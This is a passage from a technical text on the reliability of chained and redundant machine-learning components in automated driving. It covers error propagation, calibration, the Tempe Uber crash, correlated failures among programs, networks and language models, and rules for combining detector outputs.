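The chain therefore errs for 7.3% of pedestrians, although the predictor's developers could truthfully report 4% from tests with correct labels. In general, the chain's error rate is the average of the error rates that follow each kind of output, weighted by the probability of that output. Multiplying the two success rates, 95% and 96%, would imply an error rate of 8.8%, which is too high because the predictor is still correct for half of the wrong labels.

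The table also helps engineers decide what to improve. If the camera supplier halved the misses, and the detector correctly labelled the ten people it no longer missed, the number of wrong paths would fall from 73 to about 63. If the predictor's developers instead trained it to cope with wrong labels, so that it erred in 10% of those cases instead of 50%, the number would fall to 61. The second change helps slightly more and leaves the camera detector unchanged.

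In a longer chain, the analyst repeats the sum at each step and must track different kinds of error separately. If a predicted path wrongly keeps a pedestrian out of the car's lane, the car may fail to stop. If it wrongly puts the pedestrian in the lane, the car may stop needlessly with a lorry behind it. The analyst cannot calculate either hazard from a single figure for "wrong paths".

The 50% is the hardest rate to measure because wrong labels are rare. If it comes from 15 errors in 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%, so the chain's error rate could be anywhere from 6.8% to 7.8%. The engineers could get a better estimate by deliberately giving the predictor wrong labels, as long as they use mistakes the detector actually makes.

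The average can also conceal large differences between situations. Suppose that 800 of the pedestrians appeared by day and 200 at night, as in the camera detector's interface record:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong paths after a right label | 24 of 778 | 14 of 172 |
| Wrong paths after a wrong label | 7 of 14 | 8 of 16 |
| Wrong paths after a miss | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
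| Error rate of the chain | 4.9% | 17% |

At night, the predictor errs more often even when the label is right, perhaps because the positions are less accurate. If so, the "right label" category is too broad, and the analyst should split it into groups by the size of the position error.

The chain's error rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. If half of all pedestrians appeared at night instead of a fifth, the rate would rise to 10.9% without any change in either component. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, warns that any measured failure rate is only an approximation because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road. He also recommends limiting the number of consecutive errors, which a rate per pedestrian does not capture. The 7.3% applies only to the route through the camera, so how often the lidar and radar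 detectors fail on the same pedestrians needs to be measured separately.

### Passing on probabilities instead of a label

A detector normally calculates a probability for every label and then reports the most likely one. If it passes on all the probabilities, the predictor can take the alternatives into account.

Suppose the camera detector gives an object a 55% chance of being a cyclist and a 45% chance of being a pedestrian. At this location, 10% of cyclists and 60% of pedestrians cross in front of the car, and the car's rule is to brake if the chance of crossing exceeds 20%. If the predictor receives only the label "cyclist", it estimates a 10% chance of crossing and the car keeps its speed. If it receives both probabilities, it calculates 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 60%, or about 33%, and the car brakes.

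This works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose that at night the detector reports a 95% chance of a cyclist for objects that are really pedestrians 45% of the time. The predictor now calculates a 12.5% chance of crossing, and the car doesn't brake. The predictor's arithmetic is correct, and nothing in the message it received shows that the detector's probabilities are wrong.

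Passing on badly calibrated probabilities can be worse than passing on only a label. Designers who know that labels are often wrong may add a safety margin, then remove it once the detector provides uncertainty estimates, even if those estimates are too low. If the estimates are too high, the predictor spreads its forecasts over too many possible paths, and the car slows down for people who were never going to cross.

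### The nuPlan experiment

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two path predictors. Trajectron++ receives the positions and movements of other road users. HAICU has the same basic design but also receives the probabilities of their class labels. Both predict several possible futures for each road user, each with a probability and an ellipse that shows how uncertain the position is. The researchers trained both on PUP, a collection of real driving recordings that includes label probabilities.

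They then connected each predictor to the same planner, which keeps the car out of a zone around every predicted position. The zone grows with the predictor's uncertainty estimate. They ran both pipelines in closed loop on nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded trips, so the car's actions affected what happened next and other road users reacted to it. For comparison, they added a predictor that assumes every road user keeps its current velocity.

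| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, predicting 3 seconds ahead | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, predicting 8 seconds ahead | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress relative to a human driver, 8 seconds | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 seconds | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |

The overall scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is probably too large to be due to chance, but its lead over the constant-velocity predictor and all the differences at three seconds could be.

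As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment is seriously limited because nuPlan contains no label probabilities, so HAICU ran without the input that sets it apart. The closed-loop scores therefore cannot show how passing on label probabilities affects driving. At most, they show that training with such probabilities made HAICU's predictions better suited to this planner.

The researchers attribute the gain to better calibration, but their figures support this only in part. In eight-second predictions on nuPlan, HAICU did better than Trajectron++ on a measure that penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened (1.95 against 3.29, where lower is better). Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.13 for both models at eight seconds and slightly worse for HAICU at three seconds (0.19 against 0.17). HAICU's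 predictions were more concentrated, so the planner had smaller zones to avoid. They were also less accurate in position, with the best of five predictions off by 5.7 metres on average, compared with 4.7 metres for Trajectron++.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers changed the stated uncertainty by multiplying the area of each ellipse by factors from a quarter to five. HAICU scored 0.73 with its own ellipses, 0.77 with ellipses a third of the size, and 0.64 with ellipses five times the size. Trajectron++ scored 0.56, 0.58 and 0.47 respectively. Shah and colleagues describe its behaviour as erratic, though its overall score fell fairly steadily as the ellipses grew. Both pipelines drove worse when the predictor's uncertainty was exaggerated. Because the central predictions and everything else stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence in the experiment that calibration affects driving.

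### Errors whose effect fades with time

The 7.3% treats each pedestrian as a single case, but a detector produces 20 lists a second, and one error can affect later components for some time. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model this with an error rate that jumps after each upstream error and then falls back:

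λ(t) = λ₀ + Σᵤ Σⱼ αᵤ · exp(−βᵤ · (t − tᵤⱼ))

Here λ(t) is the downstream component's error rate at time t, in errors per second, and the constant λ₀ is the rate at which it makes errors of its own. The index u runs over the upstream components that feed it, and tᵤⱼ is the time of component u's j-th error, counting only errors before t. Each of these errors raises the rate by αᵤ, and βᵤ determines how quickly the effect fades. If αᵤ is zero, errors in component u have no effect downstream.

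Suppose the path predictor makes 0.1 errors per second on its own, and the camera detector has α = 0.3 per second and β = 2 per second. Just after a camera error, the predictor's error rate is 0.4 per second. Half a second later it is 0.21, and after two seconds it is almost back to 0.1. Each camera error causes an average of α/β = 0.15 extra predictor errors. If a second camera error comes half a second after the first, the rate jumps from 0.21 to 0.51, so a burst of camera errors is more dangerous at its peak than the same number spread out.

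The recordings show when each component erred but not why, so the model gives a probability for the cause. If the predictor errs half a second after a single camera error, the probability that the predictor's error originated in the predictor is 0.1 divided by 0.21, or about 48%. Reporting this probability is more honest than assigning every error to one component.

Comparing every downstream error with every earlier upstream error takes a lot of computing, so Pan and colleagues divide the recording into shorter windows and look for connections only within each one. They tested this on 5,000 seconds of artificial data with known values. With 100 windows, the estimates stayed close to the truth. With 500, the estimated jump fell from its true value of 0.3 to 0.25, and the estimate of the downstream component's own error rate rose from 0.5 to 0.53. When windows are too short, the method attributes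 some errors caused by the upstream component to the downstream one.

To test the model on something closer to a car, they simulated a vehicle that detects objects in camera images and lidar data and then combines the two to locate each object. They injected errors into both detectors at rates based on published results for snow, rain and fog. Of the seven scenarios, four had constant conditions, including one with clear weather, and three had bad weather that came and went. They simulated each scenario 30 times for 200 seconds, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds, and used it to predict the number of location errors in the last 20.

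Of the four models compared, this one's predictions were the closest overall. In steady conditions its advantage was small, and a constant error rate predicted about as well. It was clearly better only when the bad weather was intermittent. That test favoured it, because bad weather had covered 80 of the first 180 seconds but all of the last 20, so a constant rate fitted to the whole period was bound to predict too few errors for those last 20 seconds.

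Pan and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to data from real roads, where some of its assumptions look doubtful. The model assumes that a component's own error rate is constant, which does not fit a camera detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night. It also assumes that parallel components err independently once the weather is known, which would be wrong for two detectors with the same gaps in their training. Finally, it assumes that the effects of an error always fade, but a component that stores a wrong value may keep using it until something replaces it.

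### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a driving system that Uber was still developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software did in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

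The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

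| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other (from lidar) | Stays still | The software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths | None |
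| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

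The car lost some speed before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software changed her label, it started again as if she had not moved. When a wrong label lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software combined that history with the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and wrongly predicted that she would follow the lane.

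The software might have predicted that the woman would cross if it had labelled her correctly. It gave pedestrians no goal if they were away from a crossing, but it could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never gave the woman that label, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside marked places.

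Uber added the next delay deliberately, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Its software recognised an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

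The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of each delay's effect. Within its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash, so correctly predicting her path at that moment could still have prevented the crash. By the time the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The repeated loss of her earlier positions therefore probably did more harm than the one-second pause, although the pause is the most noticeable flaw in the record.

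The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have acted as a check, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

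Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on and 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In those 17, it avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk clear, rather than by stopping in time. The NTSB notes that the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She had spent 34% of the time looking down during the roughly half an hour that the car had been moving on public roads. The software did not alert her when it recognised the emergency, and the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

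The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concludes that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also blames Uber for assessing risks inadequately and supervising operators poorly. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that filmed them. A system that handles nearly every situation gives its operator little reason to stay alert, so the human check was likely to be weakest when the software failed.

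### What an interface diagram would have shown

An ordinary interface diagram would have shown the chain from the sensors to labels, predicted paths, the driving plan and the brakes. It would also have shown that two systems could command the brakes and that a switch turned one of them off, so an analyst could have seen that the operator was the only remaining check on Uber's software. A diagram of the messages to the operator would have shown that none marked the start of the one-second pause.

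The diagram would have left out the rule that erased earlier positions, because that rule operated inside the prediction process. Every label and position could arrive on time and in the right format while the software lost track of the woman's movement. The diagram also would not have shown how often labels changed, where the operator was looking, or the conflict between the two sets of radars, which took place through the air, outside any planned connection.

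Before the crash, nobody could have known the exact sequence of labels or picked out this combination of delays as the one that would kill someone. The evidence about remedies also comes from after the crash, when Uber reran the sensor data with software from September 2018 that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to the NTSB, Uber found that the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. But Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, with software that included other changes too. The result does not show how the new version would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

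Uber also dropped the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for competing brake commands, so the incompatibility had been solvable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, where false alarms may be less of a problem than at the speed of the crash.

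Much of the other information was available before the crash. Uber's engineers had written the rules about goals, earlier positions and the pause, and the NTSB says the company anticipated the risk from the system's limitations but did not manage it adequately. The road's median had a brick pattern that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross, which suggests that the city expected some to try. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so its engineers could have used the recordings to count how often a moving object's label changed and to check what happened to the predicted path each time.

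## Measuring how often components fail together

If the camera detector in the braking example misses a pedestrian, the lidar or radar detector may still find that person. The protection this gives depends on how often the detectors miss the same people. An analyst who knows only the separate error rates might multiply them and estimate that two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would both miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

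Multiplying the detectors' miss rates is valid only if the failures are independent, so that a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely. Shared training data, sensors or designs can make the failures dependent. Even detectors that share none of these can miss the same pedestrians, because some pedestrians are hard for any detector to find.

### The joint-failure formula

For two components with the same error rate p, whose errors have a correlation of r:

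joint failure rate = p² + r · p(1 − p)

If two components each fail at rate p and their failures have correlation r, they fail together at rate p² + rp(1 − p). The first term is the rate for independent failures, and the second is what dependence adds. When r is 1, the components always fail together, so the joint rate is p and the second component gives no protection. With p = 1% and r = 0.3, the joint rate is 0.01% + 0.297% = 0.307%, about 31 times the independent rate.

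The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each error counts as 1 and each correct output as 0, the correlation r is the joint failure rate minus p², divided by p(1 − p). An analyst therefore has to count joint failures to find r, because the two separate error rates don't determine it. If the components have different error rates p₁ and p₂, the joint failure rate is p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

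When p is small, the joint rate is close to r · p, so adding a second detector with r = 0.3 reduces the failure rate only about threefold, however good both detectors are. If both suppliers cut their miss rates from 1% to 0.1% and r stays at 0.3, the joint rate falls to 0.03%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.0001%, which is too low by a factor of 300, compared with 31 when the miss rates were 1%.

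### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers met this problem long before they used learned components. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and a voter accepts the output that most versions produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

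Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

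Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99.03% of the tests. If they had failed independently, more than one program would have failed on about 127 of the million tests. In fact this happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

Attending the same university does not explain why the students' programs failed on the same tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a particular program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

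Some of the shared faults came from the same omission. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, the first did too. Separate test reports would have shown quite different failure rates and no sign of a common fault.

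The experiment covered a single task, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded that multiple versions might still be worthwhile, but could be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that supports both points. The question is topical again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

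### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing but the task. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

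joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic task, two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than you would predict by multiplying their failure probabilities. The variance replaces r · p(1 − p) in the first formula.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If both sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails in 26% of cases instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

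The effect can be much larger for rare errors. According to its interface record, the camera detector missed 9 of 100 partly hidden pedestrians and 11 of 900 in full view. If the lidar detector has the same miss rates and the two detectors err independently within each group, they would miss the same pedestrian about 0.94 times per 1,000 on average. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 2% gives only 0.4 per 1,000. Partial occlusion alone therefore more than doubles the joint miss rate, even if the detectors share no training data.

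Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a designer would need to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. They assumed that almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, that the rest vary in difficulty, and that the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Under these assumptions, the designer would need 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

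### Shared errors in image recognition

Learned components also fail together, even when their developers try to make them fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports experiments on pairs of small neural networks. Some pairs were trained to recognise handwritten letters, and others to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. The experiments varied whether the two networks in a pair shared training images, architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method for setting their initial parameters.

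| Pair of networks | Correlation of errors, letters | Correlation of errors, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same training images, the rest different | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different training images, the rest the same | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only the choice of training images made a clear difference, and the errors were still strongly correlated. In the last row, each letter network was wrong about 10% of the time. By the joint-failure formula, both were wrong on about 6.5% of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent.

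Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to separate out the effect of difficulty by grouping test images according to how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty explained all the correlation and uncertainty measured difficulty well, the errors within each group would be independent. For pairs with everything different, the correlation fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group, still too high for independence. It was close to 1 in the groups where the networks were most confident. Those groups probably contained few errors, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two confident components as proof that they are right.

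Developers can also train networks to make different mistakes. The researchers trained the letter networks with a penalty for shared errors. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined output by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

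In the experiment closest to using several sensors, five networks received images of three-dimensional digits from different angles, and their average correlation was about 0.25. The task was different from the letter task and the individual networks were less accurate, so the viewpoints may not explain the whole difference in correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, so the carmaker in the braking example would have to measure the correlation for its own detectors.

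### Shared errors in language models

Where several wrong answers are possible, it also matters whether two components give the same one, because a disagreement can at least alert someone to a problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

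These comparisons partly reflect the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a shared error caused by the question is just as dangerous to a system that relies on the models' agreement. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the grader, because it counted the wrong answers they shared with the grader as correct.

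*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help holds for anyone who already knows which model is best, but the vote did beat 11 of the 15 models. The 15 models scored about 75% on average. If models with that average score had erred independently, a majority of the 15 would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

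Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test, and even a model with perfect knowledge of the law could have made them. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling issued after they were trained. Another had an answer option that gave a percentage as "thirty" in words but "10" in figures.

### How to count joint failures

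The suppliers' separate test reports can't show how often their detectors miss the same pedestrian. The carmaker has to record data from all three sensors on the same drives, run every detector on the recordings, and note which detectors missed each pedestrian. It should decide beforehand what counts as a miss, for example no detection for more than half a second.

Joint failures should be counted per pedestrian, not per video frame. At 20 frames per second, a person who stays hidden for two seconds accounts for 40 nearly identical frames, which are not 40 independent tests. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that images are probably strongly correlated until the car has moved at least a metre, and nearly unrelated after ten metres.

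The test labels need as much care as the detectors. If the company that labelled both suppliers' training images also labels the test recordings, its staff may overlook the same half-hidden people again, and the most dangerous joint misses will then not be counted. Mistaken labels can also create joint failures that never happened, as they did for some of the Colombian questions. It is therefore better for a different team to label the test recordings. Someone should also review every joint failure by hand, which is feasible because there are usually few.

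The analyst then sorts the counts by situation. For the camera and lidar detectors, the table might look like this:

| | Partly hidden | In full view | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the camera detector | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Missed by the lidar detector | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Expected joint misses if errors are independent within each group | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Actual joint misses | 2 | 0 | 2 |

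The joint miss rate is 0.2%, which gives a correlation of 0.08. Both joint misses involved hidden pedestrians, so it would be sensible to test more of these cases, but two misses are too few to support much else. The 95% confidence interval for the joint rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, which includes the 0.04% that independence predicts. The carmaker therefore cannot conclude that the detectors fail together more often than they would by chance. It also cannot conclude that they are independent, since the true joint rate might be 18 times the rate that independence predicts.

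With three detectors, the analyst must also count the pedestrians that all three miss, because the figures for pairs do not determine this number. If each pair shares two misses, all three might share two, one or none. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how several programs fail together.

For outputs such as positions and labels, the record should include whether the components made the same error. If the camera and lidar detectors both place a cyclist two metres too far left, merging their outputs makes the wrong position look more certain. If one places the cyclist too far left and the other too far right, the system can detect the conflict.

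Confidence limits should reflect how much independent evidence there is. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, which form 703 pairs. Each model belongs to 37 of the pairs, so one unusual model affects many results. They therefore estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling models rather than pairs. A carmaker could similarly resample whole drives, since pedestrians encountered on the same rainy evening have a lot in common.

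### The rule of three

Suppose the carmaker wants to show that all three detectors miss the same pedestrian less than once in 100,000 times. If the true joint rate is q, the probability of getting through n independent trials without a joint miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the carmaker needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / q ≈ 3 / q

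This is called the rule of three. For a limit of one in 100,000, the carmaker needs about 300,000 independent trials with no joint misses. If one joint miss occurs, it needs about 474,000 trials in total to make the same claim. The results apply only to the detector versions tested.

Testing the detectors separately can take far fewer trials, but only if they can be assumed to fail independently. In that case, each detector can miss up to 0.316% of pedestrians and both will still miss the same pedestrian no more than once in 100,000. About 1,200 trials of each detector without a miss would be enough to support that 0.316% rate. But if the correlation r between their misses is 0.3, two detectors with that miss rate will both miss about 0.096% of pedestrians, nearly 100 times the limit.

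Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation r to be low enough takes about as much data as measuring the joint failure rate directly, so the carmaker would save little data by measuring r first and then relying on the cheaper tests. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low.

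Under their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that the perception of a complete self-driving car is much safer than human drivers. Labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output. With two independent perception systems, 52 million images would be enough, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the two systems raises this to 37 billion.

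A small test can disprove a claim of safety much more easily than it can prove one. If two detectors both miss 0.2% of pedestrians together, a test with 1,500 pedestrians has a 95% chance of including at least one joint miss. The carmaker can find joint misses sooner by concentrating on hard situations, such as people standing between parked cars at night. To estimate the overall rate, it must then weight each situation by how often it occurs on the road.

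### Which differences help

Using different developers is not enough by itself, as the programs from the two universities showed. Among the image classifiers, separate training data reduced shared errors more than a different architecture did. In the braking example, the carmaker could therefore start by asking one supplier to use another labelling company and recordings from other cities. It should expect little benefit from a different type of network trained on the same images.

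Buying language models from different companies also seems to help only a little. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, after allowing for other characteristics. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On the other leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 points more often.

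Accuracy had a larger effect there. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement on wrong answers by about 5.5 points, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. The components designers would most like to combine are therefore the ones most likely to share mistakes. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, even when they came from different companies. That is weaker evidence, because their measure includes correct answers, and two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

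One explanation is that better training removes the errors specific to one model and leaves those that nearly every model makes. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that compilers and tests catch a programmer's individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. Flawed test questions could also contribute, because the best models make few other errors.

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to identify dissimilar models without knowing how their developers had trained them. They collected 50 answers from each of the 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' texts shared. They corrected for patterns that came only from using the same characters equally often. They compared the results with the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks.

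Models whose texts had less in common gave the same wrong answers less often, after allowing for their accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.216, 95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122) but consistent, with a negative correlation on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models makes fewer errors, so their measure is more useful for choosing which models to test together than for replacing the test.

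The most promising difference between components is one that makes different cases hard for each. Suppose that a camera detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night, while a lidar detector misses 2.25% by day and 1% at night. If a fifth of pedestrians appear at night, each detector misses 2% overall. If their errors are independent within the day and within the night, only 0.03% of pedestrians are missed by both, less than the 0.04% given by multiplying the overall rates. Eckhardt and Lee's formula never gives a joint failure rate below the rate under independence, because it describes the average for programs drawn from a single population. Eckhardt and Lee note that a particular pair can do better.

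A less accurate component can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose the carmaker has a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians and is choosing a second. One candidate also misses 1%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the existing detector's, so both would miss the same pedestrian 0.307% of the time. The other candidate misses 2%, but with a correlation of 0.05, so that pair would miss 0.09% together. If the carmaker compared only the candidates' own miss rates, it would choose the first, even though the second leaves fewer pedestrians undetected.

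The same applies to updates. The camera update described earlier halved the detector's own misses, but it raised joint misses from two to five and the correlation from 0.08 to 0.34. A supplier that tests only its own detector would report this update as an improvement.

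## Choosing and checking the rule that combines the outputs

The combining rule determines how much harm a joint miss does. If the car in the braking example brakes whenever any one detector reports a person, it fails only when all three detectors miss that person. If it brakes only when all three report a person, a single miss is enough for it to drive on. The rule also affects how often the car brakes when no one is there, so the carmaker has to consider both kinds of error when choosing it.

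| Combining rule | What it assumes | Failure it removes | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most cautious output wins | One action is the safe one in every situation | A miss by some of the components | Every component's false alarms reach the decision |
| Fixed priority | One component is better than the others wherever they disagree | Deadlock between conflicting outputs | Nothing corrects the preferred component |
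| Voting | Most components are right, and they seldom err together | One component's error, in either direction | A shared error wins the vote and looks like agreement |
| Weighted average | All components measure the same thing, with errors of known size | Much of the random error in each measurement | A compromise value that no component reported |
| Learned fusion | Inputs and component versions resemble those in training | Badly chosen fixed weights | One more learned component without a written specification |
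| A simple checker that can override a complex component | Engineers can verify the checker and its fallback action | The errors that the checker covers | Needless interventions |
| A person decides | The person has the time, evidence and authority to disagree | Errors that a human would notice | Over-reliance on the machine, or rejection of correct advice |

### Three detectors and one brake

Suppose that each detector misses 2% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of the situations where the road is clear but something, such as a shadow or a metal plate, could pass for an obstacle. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three detectors miss the same pedestrian is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. The probability that at least one raises a false alarm in such a situation is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If the car brakes only when at least two of the three detectors report an obstacle,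 it fails to brake for a pedestrian when two or three detectors miss. The probability of this is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.118%.

| The car brakes if an object is reported by | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector | 0.0008% | 2.97% |
| Two of the three | 0.118% | 0.030% |
| All three | 5.88% | 0.0001% |

The two-of-three rule has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector. The any-one rule has about 1/150 as many misses as the two-of-three rule, but about 100 times as many false alarms.

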